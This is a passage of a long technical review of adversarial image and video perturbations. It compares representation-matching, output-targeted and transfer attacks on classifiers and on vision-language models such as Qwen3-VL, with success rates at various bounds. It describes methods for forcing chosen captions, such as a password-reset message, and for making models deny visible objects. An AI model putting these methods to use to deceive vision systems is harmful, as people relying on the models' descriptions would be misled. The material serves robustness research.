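| Bound | Conv2 | FC7 |
|---|---|---|
| 5/255 | 0.79 | 0.32 |
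| 10/255 | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| 15/255 | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| 20/255 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| 25/255 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

The attack leaves less distance to the target representation at FC7 with a bound of 5/255 than at Conv2 with a bound of 25/255. At FC7, small bounds achieve most of the reduction, and raising the bound from 15/255 to 25/255 adds little.

The attack may get closer to the target at FC7 than at Conv2 partly because it has fewer values to match. Conv2 outputs 186,624 numbers, more than the attacker can adjust in the image, while FC7 outputs only 4,096, or one for every 38 inputs. But Norm2, the next step after Conv2, outputs only 43,264 numbers and gives almost the same distances as Conv2. Conv3 outputs 64,896, more than Norm2, yet the attack gets closer to the target there. So depth seems to matter independently of the number of values.

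A likelier explanation is that an early unit depends only on a small patch of the image. To imitate the target's patch, the attacker can change only the few hundred or few thousand values in that area, and small changes to fewer values add up to less. A late unit depends on most of the image, and each layer can amplify the changes it receives from the previous one. Sabour and colleagues name depth and the size of the area a unit depends on as possible factors, but did not vary them separately.

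Their other measurements also show that the change grows from layer to layer. In a network like Caffenet, many units output zero for any given image. They calculated what share of the units active for at least one of the two images, the source and the altered image, were active for both.

| Layer | Representation-targeted attack | Label-targeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| C1 (first convolution) | 78% | 94% |
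| C3 | 60% | 85% |
| C5 | 33% | 70% |
| FC7 | 12% | 39% |

At the first layer, the network's response to the altered image is still mostly like its response to the source. By FC7, the two images activate hardly any of the same units. Images reconstructed from early layers look more like the source, and those from late layers look more like the target. When the attack was aimed at C3, the reconstruction from C3 showed a mixture of both.

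### Is the linear argument enough?

If networks are close to linear over the small range the bound allows, an attacker shouldn't need the real network. The derivatives at the source image should be enough. Sabour and colleagues tested this by replacing the network with its linear approximation and solving

$$\min_{\delta}\; \big\|\varphi(x) + J\delta - \varphi(x_t)\big\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon,$$

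where the matrix J contains the derivative of every number in the representation with respect to every colour value. Then they gave the resulting image to the real network. Its representation at FC7 never got closer to the target than 80% of the original distance, at any bound they tried. The ordinary attack gets to 32% at 5/255.

This rules out the strong version of the linear explanation, in which one linear map, valid across the whole box, accounts for the match. Small effects can still add up within each step of an iterative attack, because the attack computes a new gradient after every step and so only relies on the network being roughly linear over the length of one step.

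The linearised attack might also do badly because a unit that outputs zero for the source usually has zero gradient, so the linear approximation predicts that it will stay at zero under any perturbation. But imitating the target at FC7 means turning on a largely different set of units. The linearised attack doesn't account for this change, while the ordinary attack gets new gradients as units switch on.

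*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion with a different method. Many networks are piecewise linear, which makes it possible to find every point where the slope changes along a line between two images. The original image and its fast-gradient-sign version lay on different linear pieces, and the slope changed more often in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The paper takes this to falsify the basic assumption of the linear explanation.

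In other words, the network bends more often in the direction that matters, but the number of bends doesn't show how sharp they are. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the average size of the gradient predicted almost exactly how vulnerable a network was to attacks at 0.5% of the pixel range, or about 1.3 steps. The linear estimate therefore seems good for changing a label with a very small perturbation, but poor for matching a whole representation at 5 to 25 steps.

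### Networks that have learned nothing

To test whether the effect comes from training, Sabour and colleagues also ran the attack on Caffenet with random weights. One version used the random weights from which Caffenet's training normally starts, and another used orthonormal weights, which they computed from the random ones with a standard matrix decomposition.

| Layer and weights | 5/255 | 10/255 | 25/255 |
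|---|---|---|---|
| FC7, trained | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| FC7, orthonormal random | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| FC7, plain random | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| Conv2, trained | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| Conv2, orthonormal random | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Conv2, plain random | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.61 |

At FC7, the attack came as close to the target in the orthonormal random network as in the trained one. With plain random weights, it needed a larger bound to get that close. At Conv2, both random networks were harder to attack than the trained one. Sabour and colleagues reported a difference of at most 10% for orthonormal weights, but their figures show gaps of up to 14 percentage points.

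So neither training nor a set of natural images is necessary for a small perturbation to bring two representations together, and the network's structure may be enough. This fits the proof that untrained networks already have the √d weakness. In a related theoretical result, *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) shows that one step along the gradient almost always reverses the sign of a random two-layer network's output. The step's 2-norm is only about 1/√d of the image's, or about 0.26% for 150,528 inputs.

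The table shows relative distances, so removing 88% of the distance may be a smaller achievement in the random network. A trained network has learned to place a dog far from a car, whereas a random network has not been trained to place them further apart than two dogs. The random network's answers are also meaningless before the attack, so the attack cannot make them wrong in any interesting way.

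### Features that predict the label but break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, put the cause in the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it goes along with the label on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y \cdot f(x)\big] \ge \rho > 0.$$

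It is robustly useful if this remains true after an attacker has chosen the worst allowed perturbation for each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" argues that some features are useful but not robust. These are real patterns in photographs that help predict the class, but people don't notice them and a small perturbation can reverse them. A network trained only for accuracy will use them like any other pattern, so an attacker who reverses them gives the network real evidence for the wrong class.

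In the main experiment of "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features", Ilyas et al. perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image slightly so that a trained network put it in another class, then relabelled it with that class. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled. They trained a new network on this set and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. When they had chosen the new classes at random, the network got 63.3% right, against 95.3% for a network trained on the original data and 10% for guessing. In a harder version, they gave all images of one class the same wrong label. A network that learned only from what people can see in those images would answer wrongly, but the new network still got 43.7% right. The perturbations must have contained information about the target classes that applies to real photographs.

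In another experiment, they in effect ran a representation-targeted attack. They changed a randomly chosen image until its representation in the last layer before the class scores matched that of a second image, then gave it the second image's label. The results mostly still looked like the first image. Networks trained on them still classified ordinary photographs well, even when their architecture differed from that of the network that supplied the representations. So matching a target's representation can give an image some of the features that networks in general use to recognise the target.

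The attack matches representations about as closely in a random network as in a trained one. A random network has learned no predictive features, fragile or otherwise, so fragile features can't be necessary for the match. But they may explain why the altered image also affects other networks. A sensible reading is that the architecture and the number of inputs make distant representations reachable, while the data shape which directions a trained network responds to. Repeating the relabelling experiment with perturbations computed on a random network would test this. If this reading is right, a network trained on those images should learn nothing about real photographs.

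Ilyas and colleagues allow for other causes. They cite Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that don't use such features and showed that a new network can't learn to classify from them. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) called these examples adversarial bugs and tried to measure how common they are by training four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points. If a perturbation changes the copies' outputs about as much as swapping in a real image of the target class would, it has probably changed features of the data. If their outputs barely change, it has exploited a quirk of one network.

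On CIFAR-10 and a set of photographed house numbers, a sizable share of the successful perturbations at small bounds were bugs, while above some threshold most changed data features. Bugs were also brittle: when Crawford and colleagues built perturbations designed not to affect the copies, about 86% of the images returned to their correct class after a small random crop, rotation, flip or colour change, whereas ordinary perturbations at 16/255 kept the target class about 95% of the time.

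This suggests that the smallest successful perturbations may depend most on the particular network, which matters for attacks at 1/255 to 4/255. But CIFAR-10 images have only 3,072 values. By the √d rule, a given ε has seven times the effect on a 224-pixel image, so the threshold may well be lower for the larger image.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, object that fragile features are shortcuts specific to one way of training. They found these features useful for training ordinary classifiers but much less useful for methods that learn without labels, such as filling in hidden parts of an image, while ordinary features remained useful across methods. If they are right, knowing which features an attack exploits in a classifier may be little help in predicting which it would exploit in an image encoder trained differently.

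### Too many features in too few dimensions

A more recent explanation concerns how networks store what they have learned. A layer with 4,096 numbers can represent far more than 4,096 features if each feature is a direction in the space and the directions are allowed to overlap. Researchers call this superposition. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write what the network reads out for feature j as

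$$v_j^\top h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_j^\top v_i),$$

where h is the representation, aᵢ is how strongly feature i is present and vᵢ is its direction. The sum on the right is interference from other features. On ordinary images most features are absent, so it stays small. An attacker can make many unrelated features slightly present, each with the sign that helps, and the terms add up. It is the same arithmetic as with the pixels, applied to features.

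Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that an attacker can do this at every layer, with the errors from each layer feeding into the next. They tested the idea on toy networks that squeeze 100 features into 20 units. Such a network stores more features when the features are rarer, and the networks mostly became more vulnerable as they stored more. In real networks, they could not control superposition directly, so they relied on an indirect measure.

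Stevinson and colleagues used the overlaps in a toy network to predict the best perturbation, then compared it with the ones an ordinary attack found. The cosine similarity was between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. When the toy network had as many dimensions as classes, so that nothing had to overlap, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. In small image classifiers, the overlaps still partly predicted how an attack affected the other classes. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 when the network had to fit ten classes into two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten dimensions.

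That is fairly strong evidence that superposition can cause vulnerability, though Stevinson and colleagues write that it is sufficient but not necessary. Both papers study errors in a network's output, not the imitation of a whole representation. Still, superposition is easier to reconcile with the random-weight result than fragile features are, because any linear map from 154,587 inputs to 4,096 numbers has to send some inputs in overlapping directions, whether or not the network has been trained. Gorton and Lewis note that there is no consensus on the mechanism, and the evidence here doesn't settle it.

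### Where the attack failed

Sabour and colleagues report several failures that help in judging the explanations. The attack didn't always work on low-resolution images or hand-drawn characters. With LeNet, a small early network, it succeeded on some handwritten digits and some CIFAR-10 images, but for others they had to raise the bound until traces of the target became visible in the altered image.

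The √d argument predicts failures like these. A 28 × 28 grey digit has 784 inputs, so adding up small changes has about 14 times less effect than it does in Caffenet's input. But LeNet is also much shallower than Caffenet, and digits are unlike photographs, so we can't tell from the failures which of these differences matters.

A third failure, unrelated to image size, occurred with a version of Caffenet that had been trained further to recognise photographic styles. They found that the attack on FC7 often stopped far from the target, although matching the class scores, one layer later, was still easy. They suggest that the extra training had distorted FC7 so that Euclidean distance was no longer a useful measure there. If that is right, an attack that fails with one distance measure may succeed with another.

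Sabour and colleagues tested only convolutional classifiers from 2015 or earlier, well before the vision-language models that attackers now target. Their claim that the changes were imperceptible rests on their own inspection of the altered images. They judged the distortion at 10/255 negligible and could not make out the target in any of the images at the bounds they used for photographs. They did not ask anyone else to compare the altered images with the originals.

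## How small can the bound be when the attacker has the whole model?

Sabour and colleagues used a classifier, so they could check whether it gave an altered image the target's class. A vision-language model answers in free text, which may describe the target image, the source image, a mixture of both or nothing recognisable. The smallest bound at which an attack works therefore depends on how researchers score the answers.

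### What counts as success

One option is to measure how close the altered image's representation is to the target's, without checking the model's answers. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, compared several ways of matching representations on models they had access to, then tested the altered images on commercial models. The method that came closest to the target had the lowest success rate, possibly because the images were overfitted to the models used to optimise them. Even on the attacked model, measuring the distance doesn't establish how close the representations must be to change an answer.

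The other tests score the model's output text. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Schlarmann and Hein, 2023) counts an attack as successful only if the output contains the attacker's chosen caption word for word. *Chain of Attack* (2024) measures how similar the answer is to the target text, using the text encoders of CLIP, a model that places images and texts in a shared space. The paper also counts targeted successes separately from cases where the model merely gives an unrelated answer.

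Li and colleagues introduced a keyword test, which measures the fraction of a fixed list of words about the target that appears in the model's caption. The result depends heavily on how many words must match. *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests AnyAttack, which generates perturbations with a trained network, at three levels of strictness. Against Llama 4 Maverick, AnyAttack scores 0.36 at the most lenient level, 0.14 at the middle one and 0.02 at the strictest.

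Many recent papers use a second language model to judge whether an attack succeeded. The judge compares the attacked model's descriptions of the altered image and the target image and rates their similarity from 0 to 1. A score of 0.5 or above counts as success. Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026) print the judge's full instructions in *Beyond Random Starts*, and *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) uses the same criteria and threshold. The instructions call for a high score when one description contains extra information that doesn't contradict the other.

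The measured success rate also depends on the judge. Shahgir and colleagues gave the same captions to two judges, and one counted 72.6% of the attacks as successes while the other counted 82.4%. On a second collection of photographs, the figures were 53.6% and 68.6%. The judges largely agreed on which captions were better (the correlation was 0.94), but one scored them 0.12 higher on average, which lifted many over the success threshold.

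None of these tests checks whether the source image's content has disappeared from the model's description. For example, if the source image shows a dog on stone steps and the target image shows a tabby cat sleeping on a sofa, the model might describe the altered image as "a dog and a tabby cat on stone steps".

| Test | Result for this answer |
|---|---|
| The exact target caption appears | Fails |
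| Keywords "tabby", "cat", "sleeping", "sofa" | Passes if half must match, fails if all must |
| Judge's similarity score of at least 0.5 | Probably passes, since the dog is extra information |
| Model confirms that there is a cat | Passes |
| Model denies that there is a dog | Fails |

### Forcing an exact sentence

Schlarmann and Hein ran an output-targeted attack on OpenFlamingo, an open vision-language model with 9 billion parameters. They used 500 steps of a projected gradient method on photographs of everyday scenes from COCO, a widely used dataset.

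| Target caption | 1/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| "Please reset your password" | 51.7% | 100% |
| "A person suffers severe side effects after vaccination" | 4.0% | 83.8% |

So changing each colour value by one step was sometimes enough to control the output completely, but the longer sentence needed a larger change. *Image Hijacks* (2023) similarly reports that attacks forcing a fixed string failed at the tightest bounds and were reasonably successful from 4/255.

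But these attacks optimise the perturbation for a single question. Testing whether the model now treats the photograph as a different scene requires asking it several other questions.

### Matching the image token by token

Zhang and colleagues designed their study around this. Their attack on Qwen3-VL matches the visual tokens position by position in all four sets. With N positions per set, the loss is

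$$\mathcal{L}(\delta) = -\frac{1}{4N}\sum_{s=1}^{4}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos\Big(\varphi_s^{(i)}(x+\delta),\;\varphi_s^{(i)}(x_t)\Big),$$

where φₛ⁽ⁱ⁾ is the token at position i in set s. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular, so a perfect match gives a loss of −1. They keep δ within the bound with the tanh formula and resize the target image to the source's dimensions, so that every position has a counterpart.

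An attacker usually can't achieve a perfect match. The largest images have 512 positions, each with a token of 4,096 numbers, so the four sets contain about 8.4 million numbers in total. The attacker can adjust only about 1.6 million colour values in the image to match them. Ignoring the lengths of the vectors makes the task slightly easier, but the match is still only approximate.

For still images, they asked Qwen3-VL to name the main subject of each COCO photograph in one word, and kept the 102 categories with at least five photographs. They then formed 469 pairs of source and target images, from unrelated to closely related categories. Because the attacked model supplied the labels, it should name the expected object if an altered image imitates the target perfectly. For video, they built 128 pairs in 36 categories from MSVD, a collection of short clips. Applying three attacks to each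 pair at bounds of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps produced 7,035 altered images and 1,920 altered videos.

They asked the model four questions about each one, each in a new conversation.

| Question | Passing answer | Needed for strict success |
|---|---|---|
| What is the main object? | Names the target | Yes |
| Describe the image in one sentence | Describes the target as the main object | No |
| Is there a [target]? | Yes | Yes |
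| Is there a [source]? | No | Yes |

GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model from OpenAI, judged the answers. For the main object, it had to accept synonyms but not broader or narrower terms, so "animal" would not count for a cat. Strict success also required all four answers to be valid language. The one-sentence description didn't count towards strict success, since a model describing a scene freely can choose what to emphasize.

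### Results on still images

The attack achieved almost no strict successes at 1/255. Success rose quickly at larger bounds, both on Qwen3-VL and on its predecessor Qwen2.5-VL, which has a different vision encoder and only one set of visual tokens.

| Bound | Qwen3-VL, strict success | Qwen3-VL, target confirmed | Qwen2.5-VL, strict success | Qwen2.5-VL, target confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 8.7% | 35.0% | 6.8% | 38.8% |
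| 4/255 | 38.2% | 80.6% | 33.0% | 79.5% |
| 8/255 | 64.4% | 98.3% | 66.1% | 96.4% |

At 16/255, strict success on Qwen3-VL reached 72%. With 469 pairs, sampling error alone is about ±4 percentage points at 4/255, so the two models are hard to distinguish. The similar results from two different encoders suggest that the weakness isn't specific to one of them, although both come from the same developer.

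Getting the target into the model's answers takes a much smaller perturbation than removing the source. At 4/255, the answers confirm that the target object is present in four out of five cases, but fewer than half of these cases are strict successes. Zhang and colleagues call the rest partial replacement, in which the answers confirm the target but don't name it as the main object, or still include the source. Partial replacement accounts for 42.4% of all pairs at this bound.

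The cosine loss helps explain the gap. If the source's token and the target's token at some position are perpendicular, a vector halfway between them has a cosine of 0.71 with each. The attack can therefore reduce its loss a good deal while the token is still as close to the source as to the target.

The confirmation figures are slightly too high. Another attack that Zhang and colleagues tested hardly affected the model's other answers at 1/255, yet the model still confirmed the target in 8.1% of pairs, probably because some source photographs already contain the target object or something close enough for a yes. The strict success figures may be too low, because some target photographs may also contain the source object. Zhang and colleagues chose target images by main subject only, so a photograph chosen for its dog might also show the owner. If the source category is "person", even a perfect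 imitation of that photograph would fail the denial question.

### Installing the target and removing the source

The output-targeted attack, run for comparison, reached a strict success rate of about 24% at 4/255 and stayed there up to 16/255. It did well on the main-object question, which it was optimised for, and on the similar question of whether the target was present. It did much worse on the one-sentence description and on denying that the source was present. At 4/255, 44.3% of pairs ended in partial replacement, and larger bounds made few of these complete.

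Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the loss, which rewards the target word but has no term for the source. Their alignment loss covers both tasks, because moving a token all the way to the target's also moves it away from the source's.

The plateau may also come from stopping the optimisation early. They ended each run as soon as the model would predict every token of the target word, because continuing made the model's language worse. Each step changed a colour value by at most half of 1/255, so a run that ends within eight steps changes no value by more than 4/255 and produces the same image whether the bound is 4/255 or 16/255. If many runs ended that early, raising the bound above 4/255 would not have helped the attack.

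An output-targeted attack can also make a model deny that an object is present, if the attacker optimises for that. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*, did this to four models with objects that were clearly in the picture. At 4/255 the attack succeeded in at least 98.97% of cases, and in all cases on Qwen2-VL, an older relative of the models above. So the 24% describes an attack that optimises one word for one question. An attacker who optimised the answers to several questions at once, including the denial, might do considerably better.

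The third attack, a targeted version of PA-Attack, had a strict success rate of 0% on still images at every bound. It failed in the opposite way, destroying information about the source without putting anything coherent in its place. As the bound rose from 1/255 to 16/255, the share of pairs in which the model denied the source grew from 0.4% to 30.9%, but the model named the target as the main object in at most 0.9% of pairs. On video at 16/255, it denied the source in 74.2% of pairs and named the target in 3.9%.

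This also affects how to read their outcome categories. They classify a pair as "source retention" whenever the answers are valid language and the model doesn't confirm the target. "Source retention" must therefore include many videos in which PA-Attack had made the model deny the source.

### Why PA-Attack failed

The targeted version of PA-Attack that Zhang and colleagues built compares features position by position, as their own attack does, although they describe PA-Attack's objective as global. It uses cosine similarity for the comparison. Unlike their attack, it matches only the encoder's final output, before the merger modules compress it, moves in steps of 4/255, and gives some tokens more weight than others. The weights can't matter much, since the formula never gives one token more than about 1.65 times the weight of another.

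A further experiment shows that the choice of features matters a great deal. It kept the paper's own optimiser and a bound of 4/255, and changed only which features the attack matched.

| Features matched | Strict success | Target named as main object | Target confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens only | 12.6% | 22.2% | 45.6% |
| Three later sets only | 50.1% | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| All four sets, before compression | 47.1% | 62.5% | 89.6% |
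| All four sets, after compression | 38.2% | 54.2% | 80.6% |

Matching before compression works well, so it can't be why PA-Attack fails. Matching a single set greatly lowers the success rate, but the attack on the input tokens alone still reaches 12.6%, so PA-Attack's optimiser and step size probably also contribute to its failure.

The table also includes a stronger attack than the main one. Leaving out the input tokens raises strict success on Qwen3-VL at 4/255 from 38.2% to 50.1%. The 38.2% is therefore a lower limit on what an attacker can do, and a better attack may well exceed 50.1%.

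This result seems to conflict with the finding by Du and colleagues that recolouring an object only in the three later sets never changed Qwen3-VL's answers, but the two studies intervened differently. Du and colleagues edited the tokens directly, while Zhang and colleagues changed the pixels, which affect all four sets. Their loss only determined which sets guided the optimisation. The three later sets come from layers 8, 16 and 24 of the encoder, and the input tokens come from layer 27, so an image that matches the target at layer 24 has probably moved most of the way towards it at layer 27 too. Intermediate layers may simply guide the optimiser better.

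### One step is enough for video

On video, the alignment attack reached 35.9% strict success at 1/255, close to the strict success rate for still images at 4/255. Strict success on video rose to 63.3% at 2/255. The model confirmed the target in 70.3% of pairs at 1/255. About a quarter of the videos still showed only partial replacement at larger bounds.

The comparison with still images has a serious confound, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. The videos come from a different collection, with fewer categories and different scenes, and the questions also differ, since the model could name either the main object or the main activity. Under PA-Attack at 1/255, the model confirmed the target in 16.4% of videos, twice the share for still images, but it may confirm targets more readily on these clips. Attacking single frames from the clips, treated as still images, would separate the effect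 of video from the effect of the collection.

They tested whether the number of visual tokens explains the difference. With the bound at 2/255, they varied how many frames the model sampled from each clip and made new perturbations for each setting.

| Sampling rate | Frames | Visual tokens per set | Strict success, alignment | Strict success, output-targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 per second | 4 | 896 | 57.8% | 17.2% |
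| 1 per second | 4 | 896 | 55.5% | 16.4% |
| 2 per second | 10 | 2,240 | 63.3% | 6.3% |
| 4 per second | 20 | 4,480 | 60.9% | 6.3% |

The two lowest rates sample the same four frames, so the difference between their results shows roughly how much results vary by chance. Using five times as many tokens hardly changed the alignment attack's results, so token count alone doesn't explain why it works at such small bounds. The output-targeted attack got worse with more frames, mostly because the model denied the source less often. Zhang and colleagues suggest that each additional frame gives the model more evidence of the source, which that attack has to override.

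Another difference, which stayed the same in all four settings, is that Qwen3-VL combines two video frames into each token, while a still image fills both places. If the attacker can alter the two frames independently, each token depends on twice as many adjustable values. By the linear estimate from the previous section, and assuming that the encoder's weights for the two frames are unrelated, this helps the attacker about as much as a bound 1.4 times larger. That is well short of the fourfold difference between 1/255 and 4/255.

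### Descriptions that mix two scenes

When Zhang and colleagues asked for detailed descriptions, the model often combined parts of the original and target inputs in one plausible scene, which they call semantic fusion. In one example, they altered a film clip, with a bound of 1/255, to match a clip of someone peeling potatoes. The model described someone peeling a cylindrical object with a knife, as in the target, but outdoors and with the woman and the watermark from the film. When asked for the main object or activity, it answered "banana", which appears in neither clip.

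In another example, they altered a video of a cat to match one of someone preparing a sauce. The model's output described a person pouring a creamy liquid and scraping out the bowl, but it also included a bottle with a red cap and patterned tiles in the background, which came from the cat video. Fusion also occurs in strict successes, as when the output described the tabby cat lying on the dog's stone steps.

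These are selected examples, and Zhang and colleagues don't count how often fusion happens. The share of partial replacements is a poor substitute for that count because it comes from short answers in separate conversations. The model might confirm both objects without ever describing them together.

They interpret fusion as the language model reconciling contradictory signals in a coherent story. A simpler explanation is that the perturbation changed some tokens more than others, and the model described what the tokens contained. If the background tokens still resemble the source's and the main-action tokens resemble the target's, a faithful description would mix the two. Comparing each token's similarity to the target with the corresponding part of the description would help decide between these explanations.

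A strict failure may still do harm. The description of the film clip failed only because the model named the wrong object, but anyone relying on it would be misled about what the clip shows.

### When low success means a weak attack

*Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* reports much lower success at much larger bounds of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 (12.75/255, 25.5/255 and 51/255). Zini, Addad and Kapusta matched the encoder's output for 1,000 randomly paired ImageNet photographs, using the mean squared difference and 50 optimisation steps. They asked each model for a one-sentence description and used a small language model, Granite-4.0-micro, to check whether it had the same meaning as the target's description.

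| Bound in steps | Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | FastVLM-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Phi-3.5-Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.75 | 41.2% | 26.4% | 9.2% | 2.0% |
| 25.5 | 47.1% | 27.7% | 20.9% | 1.6% |
| 51 | 45.9% | 29.5% | 25.0% | 1.6% |

Their results give reason to doubt their conclusion that Phi-3.5-Vision is highly robust to targeted attacks, which they say may make its architecture worth studying. Any perturbation that fits within 12.75 steps also fits within 51, so the best possible attack can't do worse at the larger bound. For three of the four models, quadrupling the bound changed success by less than five percentage points, and for Phi-3.5-Vision success fell slightly. If a larger bound doesn't raise success, something other than the bound is limiting the attack.

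The most likely explanation is the optimisation. The stated method is the iterative fast gradient sign method, but the printed algorithm multiplies the step size by the gradient itself, not by its sign. If the experiments used the printed version, colour values with small gradients would barely have moved in 50 steps, whatever the bound.

Results for the Qwen2.5-VL family show the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues reached a 66.1% success rate at 8/255 on the 7-billion-parameter version, under a stricter criterion, while Zini and colleagues reached 9.2% at 12.75/255 on the 3-billion-parameter one. The photographs and model sizes differ, but those differences are unlikely to explain why the success rate was seven times higher with the smaller bound and stricter criterion.

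Schlarmann and Hein attacked 100 COCO photographs at 1/255 and varied only the number of steps to measure its effect.

| Optimisation steps | 10 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted success | 0% | 12% | 56% | 69% | 83% |

Someone who stopped after 10 steps would have concluded that the model was immune. For comparison, *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) uses 10,000 steps for its targeted tests. An untargeted attack needs far fewer steps. A standard score for caption quality dropped from 73.9 after one step to 19.4 after 100. This fits the results of Zini and colleagues, whose untargeted attack succeeded at least 93% of the time on all four models, including Phi-3.5-Vision. Phi-3.5-Vision's encoder clearly doesn't keep its output stable.

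The optimiser also matters. Wang and colleagues failed to make LLaVA, an open model built on a CLIP encoder, produce chosen sentences with ordinary projected gradient descent, so they switched to Adam and a smooth formula that keeps each value within its interval, much like the tanh method. At a bound no larger than 16/255, the new attack produced the exact sentence in 83% to 100% of cases on LLaVA, depending on the question. On Phi3, an earlier model in the Phi family, the range was 78% to 96%, and Phi3 denied a visible object in 99.8% of cases at 4/255. These results make the 2% on Phi-3.5-Vision look much more like a failed attack than a sign of a robust architecture, though they don't prove that matching representations would work on that model, since the version, the goal and the loss all differ.

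On LLaVA-1.5, Zhang and colleagues' optimisation didn't converge within 500 steps, and they left the model out of their results. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) shows that LLaVA isn't robust to perturbations of this size. It tested several versions with an output-targeted attack at 4/255 and had people judge the answers. The attack succeeded only on the version with the ordinary CLIP encoder. But making the model output a chosen sentence may require a smaller change to the tokens than imitating a whole photograph. The alignment attack might therefore still fail on LLaVA with more steps, and the 500-step run doesn't show whether it would.

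### Untested conditions

Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol as their only judge and didn't compare its decisions with people's. Shahgir and colleagues found differences of 10 to 15 points between judges, but these came from similarity scores with a cut-off. Yes-or-no answers leave less room for disagreement, so the error is probably smaller here. The main-object question is more prone to error because the judge has to decide what counts as an unambiguous synonym.

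Zhang and colleagues deliberately left out compression and rescaling to measure what the substitution alone requires, and they note that the bounds for a practical attack would differ. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) gives reason to expect that such processing matters. When strong random transformations were applied to attacked images before they reached the model, ordinary models recovered from near-zero performance to roughly the level of models with robust encoders. The attacker in that test had access to the model but didn't know about the transformations. Video platforms routinely re-encode uploads, which could easily destroy a perturbation of one step per colour value.

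Zhang and colleagues did not show the altered images or videos to viewers. Zini and colleagues also report no test with viewers, but they call an image altered within a bound of 0.05 visually indistinguishable from the original, even though its colour values can differ by more than 12 steps.

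## Why do attacks on models the attacker cannot inspect use larger bounds?

Most commercial vision-language models have private weights, so an attacker has to make the perturbation on a surrogate model and rely on it transferring. Studies of such attacks mostly use a bound of 16/255. The white-box attack made Qwen3-VL confirm the target object in four out of five photographs at a quarter of that bound, 4/255.

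### What carries over to another network

A surrogate's gradient shows which way to move each colour value to affect that surrogate. Part of the gradient comes from what many networks have in common, such as features that help to recognise cats. The rest depends on the surrogate's own weights and architecture, and following it does little to any other network. Each colour value can only move one way, so if the attacker raises a value because of a quirk of the surrogate, and the attacked model would have responded to lowering it, that change works against the attack.

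A rough calculation shows how much this costs. Let g be the surrogate's gradient and h the attacked model's gradient, which the attacker can't see. The attacker sets δ from the signs of g, although the signs of h would be best. If the entries of both gradients are roughly normally distributed, then to first order

$$\frac{\text{effect of using the signs of } g}{\text{effect of using the signs of } h} \approx \cos(g, h).$$

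With a cosine of 0.2, the attacker gets a fifth of the possible effect and needs five times the bound to make up for it.

A partial match is often enough to cause an error but seldom the error the attacker chose, as Sabour and colleagues found when they tested their altered images on other networks. *Patch-wise++ Perturbation for Adversarial Targeted Attacks* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) suggests this happens because different networks rely on different regions of a photograph and draw class boundaries differently. Most real photographs of a scale lie where all the networks' versions of the class "scale" overlap, so the networks agree on them. An image optimised on one network may lie inside that network's version of the class but outside the other networks' versions.

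Gao, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Space Targeted Attacks by Statistic Alignment*, found that targeted attacks rarely transferred between ordinary classifiers. They altered 5,000 ImageNet photographs to match a target image's representation in one network, then tested them on other networks. When the target class was chosen at random, the most effective version of their attack produced it in 0.28% to 7.36% of cases, depending on the pair of networks. Success also depended heavily on the target class, and in one set of tests it fell from 38% for the photograph's second most likely class to under 2% for its thousandth.

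They also criticise the standard position-by-position comparison of representations. It treats a cat on the left of a picture as very different from a cat on the right, so the attack uses some of its perturbation to copy the layout. Comparing the overall statistics of the features, regardless of position, raised success from 1.78% to 6.08% for one pair of networks. The white-box attack on Qwen3-VL did well by matching every visual token to its counterpart, so copying the layout closely may help on the attacked model itself but use up perturbation without helping on others.

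### Better surrogates and better matching

Three changes since 2023 have made targeted transfer much more successful on vision-language models. The first was AttackVLM's use of CLIP and similar encoders as surrogates. Many vision-language models contain an encoder of this kind, so the surrogate and the attacked model probably have more in common than two arbitrary classifiers do. AttackVLM also showed that matching the altered image to a target image works better than matching it to a target text. *SGHA-Attack* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on 1,000 ImageNet photographs at 8/255. LLaVA gave the target description in 27.6% of cases when the attack matched the text and in 61.0% when it matched an image generated from that text.

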